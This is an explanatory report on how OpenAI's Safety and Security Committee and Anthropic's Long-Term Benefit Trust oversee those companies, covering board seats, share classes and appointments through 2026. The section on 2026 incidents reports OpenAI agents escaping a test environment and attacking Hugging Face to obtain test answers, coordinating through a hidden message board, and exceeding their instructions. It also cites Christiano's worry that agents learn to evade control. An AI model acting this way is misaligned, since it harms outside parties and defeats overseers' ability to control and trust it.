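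In September 2024, Kolter became chairman of the committee, Altman left it, and the nonprofit board passed a written resolution giving it formal authority over safety and security. By November 2025 it had four members, including Nakasone, all of them directors. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* He said its work covered not only existential risks but the whole range of safety problems, such as a malicious text tricking an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) into leaking data.

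Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of staff first assesses whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough. The board committee oversees this process and can set stricter requirements than the framework's. It can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's risk limits.

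Kolter gave the only detailed public evidence that the committee has used its power. In November 2025 he would not say whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its questions or requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, found this encouraging but noted that the dates and reasons remained secret.

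His testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever the company submits. It is unclear how much the delays improved safety, because a delay could mean anything from a few days' extra testing to a major change in the model. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them for a major sacrifice.

### What the attorneys general required in 2025

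OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan, the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, subject to conditions.

The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A stake of that size would not normally give an owner control, but the foundation has a special class of shares, Class N, that lets its board appoint and remove all the company's directors. OpenAI set out these rights in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission,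 sell major assets or create other shares that can vote for directors.

These rights last only while the foundation holds the Class N shares, and its board can give them up. But the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

The most important safety condition is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the two. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this requirement among the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured.

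The attorneys general also kept the Safety and Security Committee in the foundation, where its members' duty is to the charity's mission. OpenAI promised a contract between the foundation and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chairman cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

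Kolter is entitled to whatever executives tell the company's board, which puts him in a better position than the directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. But if executives don't tell the board about an incident, he would have to learn of it through the committee's own reviews.

A second weakness is that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security matter. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If executives can classify a decision as purely commercial, the company's directors may weigh profits again and the committee loses its right to approve the decision.

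On independence, the attorneys general set three main conditions:

- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment.
- Within a year, the foundation must have a second director, besides the committee's chairman, who does not sit on the company's board.
- Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

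The company's board itself decides which directors are independent. Altman is the only employee on the board, but Not For Private Gain counted six of the foundation's ten directors, including Altman, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer, and the banks that Vélez and Vince run are also customers. Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

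Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff wants the product to be available, but it also suffers if ChatGPT is unsafe. An investor in data centres has a more direct interest in AI companies continuing to grow quickly.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change was that the attorneys general could now hold OpenAI to them. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

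### The committee and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its review of the attack and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls (OpenAI (2026)).

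It is not known what the committee had heard before the attack. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline of earlier warnings. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. If executives told the committee about these events and it did nothing, it exercised poor judgment. If executives did not tell the committee, the problem was the flow of information, as in 2022.

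The attack also exposed a limit of the committee's best-known power, which is to halt releases. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a halt could not have stopped it. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development. But to use it, part-time directors would need to know about tests that take place every day and, unlike a product launch, offer no obvious moment for a review.

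OpenAI's next major model, Astra, raised a similar problem before its release. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, stating that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

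OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, because the existing version did not specify what safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI gave Astra that rating without updating the framework. This is a fairer test of the committee than the Hugging Face attack, because the gap was visible in a published document. The committee may have raised the gap privately, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. But OpenAI should have started the revision before a serious incident occurred.

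OpenAI began releasing Astra a few days later. The committee presumably approved the release, since it has the final say on new models, but neither OpenAI nor Kolter has explained how it decided. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

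### Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano had joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee. According to the announcement, he also attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining that board.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 he left Anthropic's Trust, and that month SiliconANGLE (2024) reported his appointment to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano is still a senior technical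 advisor there.

In his government work at the center, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, including competitors' models. The foundation did not announce any recusals from its own decisions, so he can participate fully in the committee's work.

Christiano gave two main reasons for thinking the danger had become urgent. First, AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research, and each generation could then quickly build a better one. He thought full automation could be several months to several years away. Second, companies train agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility.

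He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". In his view, a developer can act alone by strengthening its safeguards, slowing development when necessary and publishing evidence about the risks. He did not intend his appointment to endorse or criticise OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

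The appointment also seems to meet a legal deadline of late October 2026 for OpenAI to have a second foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano's observer role satisfies that condition. But the deadline does not explain why OpenAI chose him, because OpenAI could have taken an existing director off the company's board or appointed someone less worried about losing control of AI.

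### Christiano's powers compared with Toner's and McCauley's

Christiano has less power over the company as a whole than Toner and McCauley had, but more formal power over the release of models.

| | Toner and McCauley, November 2023 | Christiano, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the nonprofit board | 2 of 6 | 1 of 11 |
| Release of models | No safety committee; the full board could intervene | A vote on a committee that can halt releases |
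| Dismissal of the chief executive | A direct vote | A vote on who sits on the company's board, but no vote on that board |
| Information | Reports from executives; a right to inspect the charity's records | Committee briefings; attendance at the company's board meetings |

Toner and McCauley needed two allies to dismiss Altman when all six directors voted. If the foundation's board still decides by simple majority, Christiano would need five allies among the other ten directors to replace members of the company's board, which could then dismiss Altman. Even with Kolter's support, he would need four of the remaining nine directors, all of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

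He has a much better chance of winning a vote on the committee. If its other members are still the four who served in November 2025, he has one vote in five and needs two allies. Delaying a model is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, as Toner and McCauley's board did, and is less likely to set off the kind of revolt that defeated that board.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued that Christiano's technical judgment and government experience would strengthen the committee's oversight. The foundation added that its governance was better with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The argument is plausible, although boards normally make such statements when they appoint someone. Kolter is an expert on making models robust, and Christiano has spent years on the separate problem of models that pursue the wrong goals. A specialist can notice when a reassuring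 test result proves little, which a lawyer or banker might miss.

The opposing view is that one more expert cannot make up for a weak oversight arrangement. Not For Private Gain made most of this case before Christiano's appointment. It found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consists of part-time directors. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the chairman sees the foundation that way, Christiano may struggle to get the staff and information he needs, and his colleagues can also outvote him.

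Kolter's testimony is the best reason to think that one member can still make a difference. He said the committee's questions had often delayed a model without any formal request, so Christiano could affect a release by asking for evidence the company does not yet have. That influence depends on the company's willingness to wait for an answer, and it hardly extends beyond safety. Having only one vote limits Christiano much more on matters such as a stock market listing or Altman's position.

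OpenAI made two cautious decisions within three weeks of his arrival. It paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and on 28 September it said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Neither report mentions the committee. It may have asked for the delay, or staff may have decided on it before the committee had to.

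## How did people with effective altruism ties join Anthropic's board and Trust?

Investors in Anthropic's first major funding round elected Luke Muehlhauser to its board. In 2023 the board chose the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, at least three of whom had documented ties to effective altruism. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors.

### Luke Muehlhauser's seat on the board

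Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no charity controlling it, and different groups of stockholders chose different directors, as in many start-ups.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the board as it stood in July 2023. Dario Amodei was on it as chief executive, and Daniela Amodei represented the common stockholders. Muehlhauser represented the investors from Series A, the first major funding round, in 2021. The fourth director was Yasmin Razavi, who had led a later round, Series C.

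It is unclear exactly when Muehlhauser joined or who proposed him. He could not have held the Series A investors' seat before they invested, so he must have joined between 2021 and July 2023.

Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board was part of Open Philanthropy's grant proposal. Muehlhauser, by contrast, needed investors' votes to join Anthropic's board, and the investors could have elected someone from outside Open Philanthropy. They had a plausible reason to want him, since Anthropic described itself as a safety-first company and he had spent years deciding which work on AI governance to fund. But they were not obliged to pick another safety specialist after him.

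In late May 2024, Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser himself said more specifically that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's advocacy on AI policy. Grants for work on regulation could help or hurt Anthropic, so people could question his motives while he served both organisations. Some observers doubted that he needed to resign over this, because they thought Open Philanthropy mostly funded policy work that Anthropic already supported.

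The Series A investors were about to lose the seat anyway. Vox had reported that the right to fill it would pass to the Trust once Anthropic reached certain milestones. When Muehlhauser left, the Trust had the power to elect one of the five directors, and Time reported that this would rise to two in July 2024 and three in November. By the end of that year, Muehlhauser would probably have needed the trustees' support to stay. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats, none of them reserved for the Series A investors.

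### How Anthropic found the first trustees

Anthropic had planned something like the Trust since 2021. Its Series A documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the time in between to improve the legal design and consider candidates. It thanked several outside lawyers and academics for helping with the design, but did not say who ran the search for trustees.

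The search and interviews took a year. Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits and where the technology was heading. The criteria did not include a tie to effective altruism. Anthropic said the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise (organisations that use business methods for social aims).

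Accounts differ on who chose the trustees. Anthropic said its board did. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told Vox that the board chose them together with "some observers, a cross-section of Anthropic stakeholders". Time reported that Anthropic's executives picked them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says only that the company chose them. These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because the Amodeis were both directors and executives. Board observers attend meetings without a vote and often represent investors, but it is unclear who these observers were or how much influence they had.

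The board was probably even smaller for most of the search. Razavi holds a seat that Anthropic created for its later investors only when the Series C round closed. The first trustees were in place by June 2023, so much of the year-long search must have happened before she could join.

That leaves the Amodeis and, if he had already joined, Muehlhauser, all of whom had connections through work or family to Open Philanthropy, the movement's main AI funder. Other directors may have served and left without public notice. But on the available evidence, people close to Open Philanthropy made up most or all of the board that looked for Anthropic's overseers.

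### The five trustees' expertise and ties

| Trustee | Position in 2023 | Relevant expertise | Documented tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation | National security and public policy; former senior aide in the Biden White House | None confirmed |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action | Running a global development charity | None confirmed |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Running a global health organisation; co-founder of IDinsight | Former managing director of GiveWell |
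| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | AI alignment; former senior scientist at OpenAI | Former technical advisor to Open Philanthropy |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US | Running a charity | The position itself |

Matheny and Christiano were the easiest to justify on expertise alone. Matheny had worked on policy at the highest level of government, and RAND advises governments on security. Christiano had spent years on the technical problem that Anthropic said it was founded to address. He also had the closest ties of the five to the people choosing him, since he was Dario Amodei's former colleague and housemate.

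Shah's tie to effective altruism is stronger than his job in 2023 suggests, because he had been managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky had called an effective altruist organisation. GiveWell works mostly on global health, so his time there is weak evidence of his opinions on AI. It is better evidence that he already knew people in the movement.

Bahl and Shah both had experience running large organisations that serve poor countries. According to Time, Anthropic's founders considered social enterprise one of the fields that mattered to the company's mission. That experience is less clearly useful for judging whether a company is taking enough care over a dangerous AI model. But a trustee's main task is to choose directors, and someone who has run a large charity has probably hired senior people and answered to a board.

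Robinson's selection is the hardest to explain without effective altruism. Anthropic listed only his post at Effective Ventures US and did not explain which of its four fields he represented. He may have had other qualifications that the announcement omitted, but his selection is critics' clearest example. Vox wrote that the list of trustees was impressive but seemed "to draw disproportionately from one particular social movement".

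### The rules for later trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, but serving trustees now elect new ones. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way a hospital's directors choose their successors. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views. Israel told Vox that executives could not veto the trustees' choice.

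Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explain that short terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. Trustees can be re-elected, and Bahl and Robinson both stayed for about two and a half years. Without re-election, five part-time trustees would spend much of their time looking for replacements, and the Trust would keep losing people who knew how Anthropic worked.

Trustees may not buy or hold Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions, so they do not profit if Anthropic does well. In 2023 Anthropic said their pay would be "modest". By October 2026, each trustee received $400,000 a year in cash, and Shah received another $25,000 as chair, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which took the figures from the company's prospectus.

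That pay is close to the $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock that Anthropic planned to give each outside director every year after it went public. Unlike the value of a director's stock, a trustee's fee doesn't depend on the share price, so a trustee who delays a profitable model loses nothing directly.

But $400,000 a year is a large sum for part-time work and gives trustees a reason to want re-election, which their fellow trustees decide rather than Anthropic's stockholders. If the duty to consult the chief executive also covers reappointments, which is unclear, a trustee who often opposed the company might worry about what the chief executive would tell the others. The chief executive could not block the reappointment, so the risk is smaller than it would be if the company chose the trustees.

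loops points out that the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders know these rules only from descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers. The published accounts do not explain, for example, what majority the trustees need to elect someone or what happens if they cannot agree.

### How self-selection can preserve an outlook or change it

A group that chooses its own members can keep the same outlook long after its founders leave. Suppose three of five trustees share a view of AI that the other two don't, and a simple majority of the remaining trustees fills any vacancy. If one of the other two leaves, the three can choose a replacement who shares their view, and the majority grows to four. One-year terms can speed this up, because the majority can decline to re-elect a trustee who disagrees instead of waiting for that trustee to resign.

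This can happen without the trustees intending it. People tend to recommend candidates whose judgment they know and trust, and they meet many of them through work. A trustee from a charity that evaluates other charities will know different people from a trustee who has worked at the Pentagon.

The same rule can also weaken a majority. If one of the three like-minded trustees leaves, the remaining four are split evenly, and neither side can elect a successor without persuading someone on the other. This makes a compromise candidate more likely. Trustees may also look outside their own circle for someone with knowledge they think the group lacks.

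Matheny stepped down from Anthropic's Trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano left the following April. The only remaining trustees were founding members Shah, Bahl and Robinson. Two of the three had ties to effective altruism, and those two could have appointed more people from the movement without anyone else's support.

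The trustees chose Richard Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and, as Anthropic noted, spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. Later trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October 2026 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. None of the three is known for work in an effective altruism organisation. The first trustees to select new members could have preserved the original mix of trustees, but the mix changed.

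The duty to consult may have encouraged this change. Anthropic sells to governments and large businesses, so it benefits from trustees whom those customers respect, and its chief executive can recommend such people whenever a vacancy arises. The trustees may equally have wanted this expertise. Because the consultations are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees led the change or followed Anthropic's advice.

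The standard for trustees may also have changed, but the evidence is weak. In 2023 Anthropic asked for a deep understanding of AI. Shah did not mention this when Bernanke joined, but praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and said the Trust looked for these qualities (Anthropic). That was a single remark about a new colleague, and a second Financial Express article reports that the 2026 prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise.

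In 2023, critics worried that too many trustees came from a movement concerned about AI risk. By October 2026, the complaint had nearly reversed. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's membership had changed almost completely in between, so both criticisms could have been right when they were made.

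### Did Anthropic choose from its founders' own circle?

Anthropic's requirements partly explain the overlap with effective altruism. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for companies that build it, and most of them own shares in their employer or a competitor. Anthropic excluded anyone with a financial stake in the company and offered modest pay, which made candidates from universities, charities and research institutes more likely. Many of the organizations of these kinds that worked on AI safety had funding from Open Philanthropy.

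This explains Christiano's selection better than it explains the choice of three charity executives from outside AI research. Thousands of people have run successful charities, so it is probably not a coincidence that Anthropic chose one who worked for an effective altruism organisation and another who had helped lead GiveWell.

The requirement to understand AI's risks could also explain some of this. In 2022, when the search probably began, most global health executives had little reason to think about catastrophic risks from AI. Those with friends or colleagues in effective altruism were much more likely to have encountered the subject, because the movement worked on both global health and AI risk. A board that searched widely for people who knew about charities and took AI risk seriously would therefore still have found many of its candidates in the movement.

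The founders' personal connections could have influenced the choices alongside these criteria. One of Anthropic's stated criteria was character, which the Amodeis and Muehlhauser could judge more easily in someone they knew, or whom a trusted friend recommended, than in a stranger. But people who think alike tend to find one another thoughtful, so a sincere search for good judgment can produce trustees who share the company's blind spots. The connections between the two circles kept growing after 2023, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky.

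Anthropic has answered the criticism only indirectly in its public statements. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it up as an example for others. It also said it was grateful that the founding trustees had accepted and expected their insight and judgment to be invaluable. When Bahl's and Robinson's terms ended in January 2026, Anthropic praised them without explaining why it had chosen them over other candidates. Daniela Amodei said the Trust "would not be where it is today without them", and Shah said they had helped build it "from the ground up" (Anthropic).

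The most useful missing evidence is a list of the candidates Anthropic rejected. The expertise explanation would be much stronger if the board interviewed many people from outside the movement and still chose these five. But if nearly everyone it interviewed already knew the founders or worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, the year-long search was narrower than it sounds.

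## What power does the Trust have over Anthropic?

The trustees' main power is to choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors. They cannot give the company orders, block the release of a model or dismiss the chief executive. From November 2024 they could fill three of the board's five seats, a majority. Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026, they can fill three of seven seats on their own. To fill a fourth, they need the approval of a board committee, which the founders will probably control.

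### The 2023 design

Anthropic created the Trust's Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The stock at first carried a very small financial claim on the company, according to Morley and colleagues, but the single Class T share described in the 2026 prospectus carries none.

The trustees must use this power to serve the Trust's purpose, which is the same as the company's. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can go to court if a trustee neglects them, but Anthropic's is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which exists to serve a purpose instead. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission, so a trustee who ignored the stockholders entirely would break the rules.

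The Trust's right to elect directors grew from one of the five seats to three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said it went slowly because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untested design and because it thought a young company worked best with few people to satisfy. It expected checks and balances to matter more as its effects on society grew.

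TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, which drew on a copy of the incorporation documents, reported that Anthropic had passed the necessary fundraising milestones by May 2024. This moved the schedule forward, so the second and third seats came as early as July and November of that year.

The Trust has not always filled board seats as soon as it had the right to. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that Anthropic first announced a Trust-appointed majority in April 2026, about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to one. Within six weeks, a resignation had left the board evenly split between Trust appointees and other directors. The trustees may have been waiting for good candidates, but the delays left the Trust with fewer appointees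 voting on the board than it was entitled to.

### Notice and information

The Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. One such right is in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document a Delaware company files with the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, reported that from July 2024 Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the total votes.

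Five days is very little time for part-time trustees to understand a takeover, take legal advice and agree on a response. The 50% threshold is also high, since an investor could gain a lot of influence with a smaller stake. ailabwatch would have preferred 2%, but said it did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit. The trustees therefore have a better legal claim to information than most outsiders. But like OpenAI's directors before 2023, they have to know enough to ask, and the agreement leaves Anthropic some room to argue about what is reasonable.

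### How stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the Trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree to it, but only before the Trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders approves it, whether or not the trustees agree.

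The third is controversial. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and said that the required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not publish the percentages. ailabwatch obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware in 2024 and found that stockholders could reach the threshold in either of two ways. The percentages rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its third seat.

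| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way: approval by each of three groups | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Second way: approval by all voting stock together, excluding Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Before November 2025, the first way required slightly more than half of each group rather than a supermajority, so ailabwatch said Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules.

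The later threshold was much harder to reach. In September 2026 the seven founders each held between 241 million and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express. If their voting stock was divided about as evenly a year earlier, five founders would have had only 71% of it, so two founders who wanted to protect the Trust could have blocked the first way by voting together.

Changing the Trust's rights in the certificate also required the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four of five directors. When the Trust had elected one director, the other four could approve a change by themselves. Once it had elected two, the other three needed the vote of at least one of them, and if it had elected three, the other two would have needed two of those votes. This was a substantial protection, provided the trustees had chosen directors who valued the Trust.

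### The case that the Trust was weak

The trust agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the Trust's terms. Neither the amount of stock nor the length of time is public. ailabwatch's most serious concern was that this could be an easy way for Anthropic or its investors to undermine the trustees. The certificate did not resolve that concern, because important rules are in the trust agreement, which is unpublished.

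The enforcement clause has a more innocent explanation. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take a negligent trustee to court, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone else to do so. Enforcing the terms should then mean making the trustees follow their own rules, not overruling decisions they are entitled to make. The blog's author later found this explanation plausible and thought the voting thresholds reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement. That request is fair, since outsiders cannot otherwise check how narrowly Anthropic wrote the clause.

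The second gap was the ownership of the voting stock. An 85% threshold protects the trustees much less if a few close allies hold the votes than if many independent people do. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so critics worried that the two companies could vote together against the trustees. This was less of a concern by the time of the listing because, according to thezvi, both companies hold a class of stock with no ordinary vote.

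A third weakness was that electing a majority of the board might not give the Trust control of it. By March 2025, Anthropic's certificate gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie, except where he had a conflict of interest. Under the certificate, certain decisions could also require the support of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of the directors, which on a board of five means four people. Those decisions were listed in another unpublished agreement. If they included dismissing the chief executive, a majority of three directors elected by the Trust could not have done it alone.

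Anthropic responded to the general criticism by saying that nobody had tried this arrangement before. It wanted the Trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but also wanted to be able to fix the design if it turned out badly. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement and to need the failsafe less as it gained experience. The need to fix an untested design is a good reason to have some way to amend the Trust, but a weaker reason to keep the trust agreement private, because publishing the rules would not have made them harder to change.

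ailabwatch did not find a major flaw in the certificate, and thought several of its protections were consistent with a sincere attempt to make the Trust independent. The author also warned that someone without training in corporate law could easily miss a loophole.

### Anthropic's claim that it could not have OpenAI's crisis

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. Dario Amodei was a little more cautious, saying that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen".

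Israel was right about the Trust at the time, because the Trust had not yet elected any directors. A lasting difference between the companies was that OpenAI's directors chose one another and had no duty to investors, whereas Anthropic's investors and other stockholders elected part of its board. Trustees who wanted to remove the chief executive would have had to work through directors, some of whom they had not chosen.

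The claim became harder to defend as the Trust gained seats. From November 2024 the trustees could in principle have elected three like-minded directors, a majority of a full board of five. Only a special voting rule of the kind added by 2025 would then have protected Amodei. His own phrase, "much harder", was more accurate than Israel's description.

The legal structure also does not remove the pressure that defeated OpenAI's directors. Altman returned because employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation cannot prevent its employees from leaving.

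The assurance also had a drawback for anyone relying on the Trust to restrain the company, because whatever makes it harder for trustees to cause a sudden crisis by removing a trusted chief executive also makes it harder for them to remove a reckless one. Israel's answer probably reassured Anthropic's investors more than it reassured AI safety advocates.

### The share classes in the 2026 prospectus

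Anthropic reorganised its stock before going public. The new structure has five classes of common stock, described by Financial Express and thezvi.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits and assets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain special matters | No |
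| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds one share | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |

Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Its share keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own Class A shares, so together they have somewhat more than 50.1%.

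Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore determine the result of a general stockholder vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei have two of the seven votes and need two more for a majority. This spreads power more widely than giving one chief executive a majority, although the seven have worked closely together since before they left OpenAI.

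The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus acknowledges that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted merger. The founders gained most of the new power, so protection from outside investors does not necessarily strengthen the Trust.

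### Seven seats on the board

An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News gives the rules for filling the board's seven seats:

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Can the Trust remove the director alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | Yes |
| 3 | Other stockholders, with Founder LLC holding 50.1% of the vote | No |
| 1 | The Trust nominates; the board's nominating committee must consent | No, the committee must consent |

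The Associated Press expected the founders to control the nominating committee, which limits the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Stock exchanges normally want independent directors in this role, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's right to elect a majority, so an Anthropic executive can sit on the committee.

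The prospectus states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with their directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

Both statements are accurate if the seventh director counts as a Class T director. The Trust's three seats and the seventh make a majority of four out of seven, but the trustees can remove only three of those four directors without the committee's consent. The word "generally" in the prospectus allows for this exception, though a reader who saw only that sentence would probably think the Trust had more power than it does.

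The seventh seat also limits the founders. They can reject the Trust's nominee but cannot fill the seat with someone the Trust has not nominated. If the seat stays empty, each side has chosen three directors.

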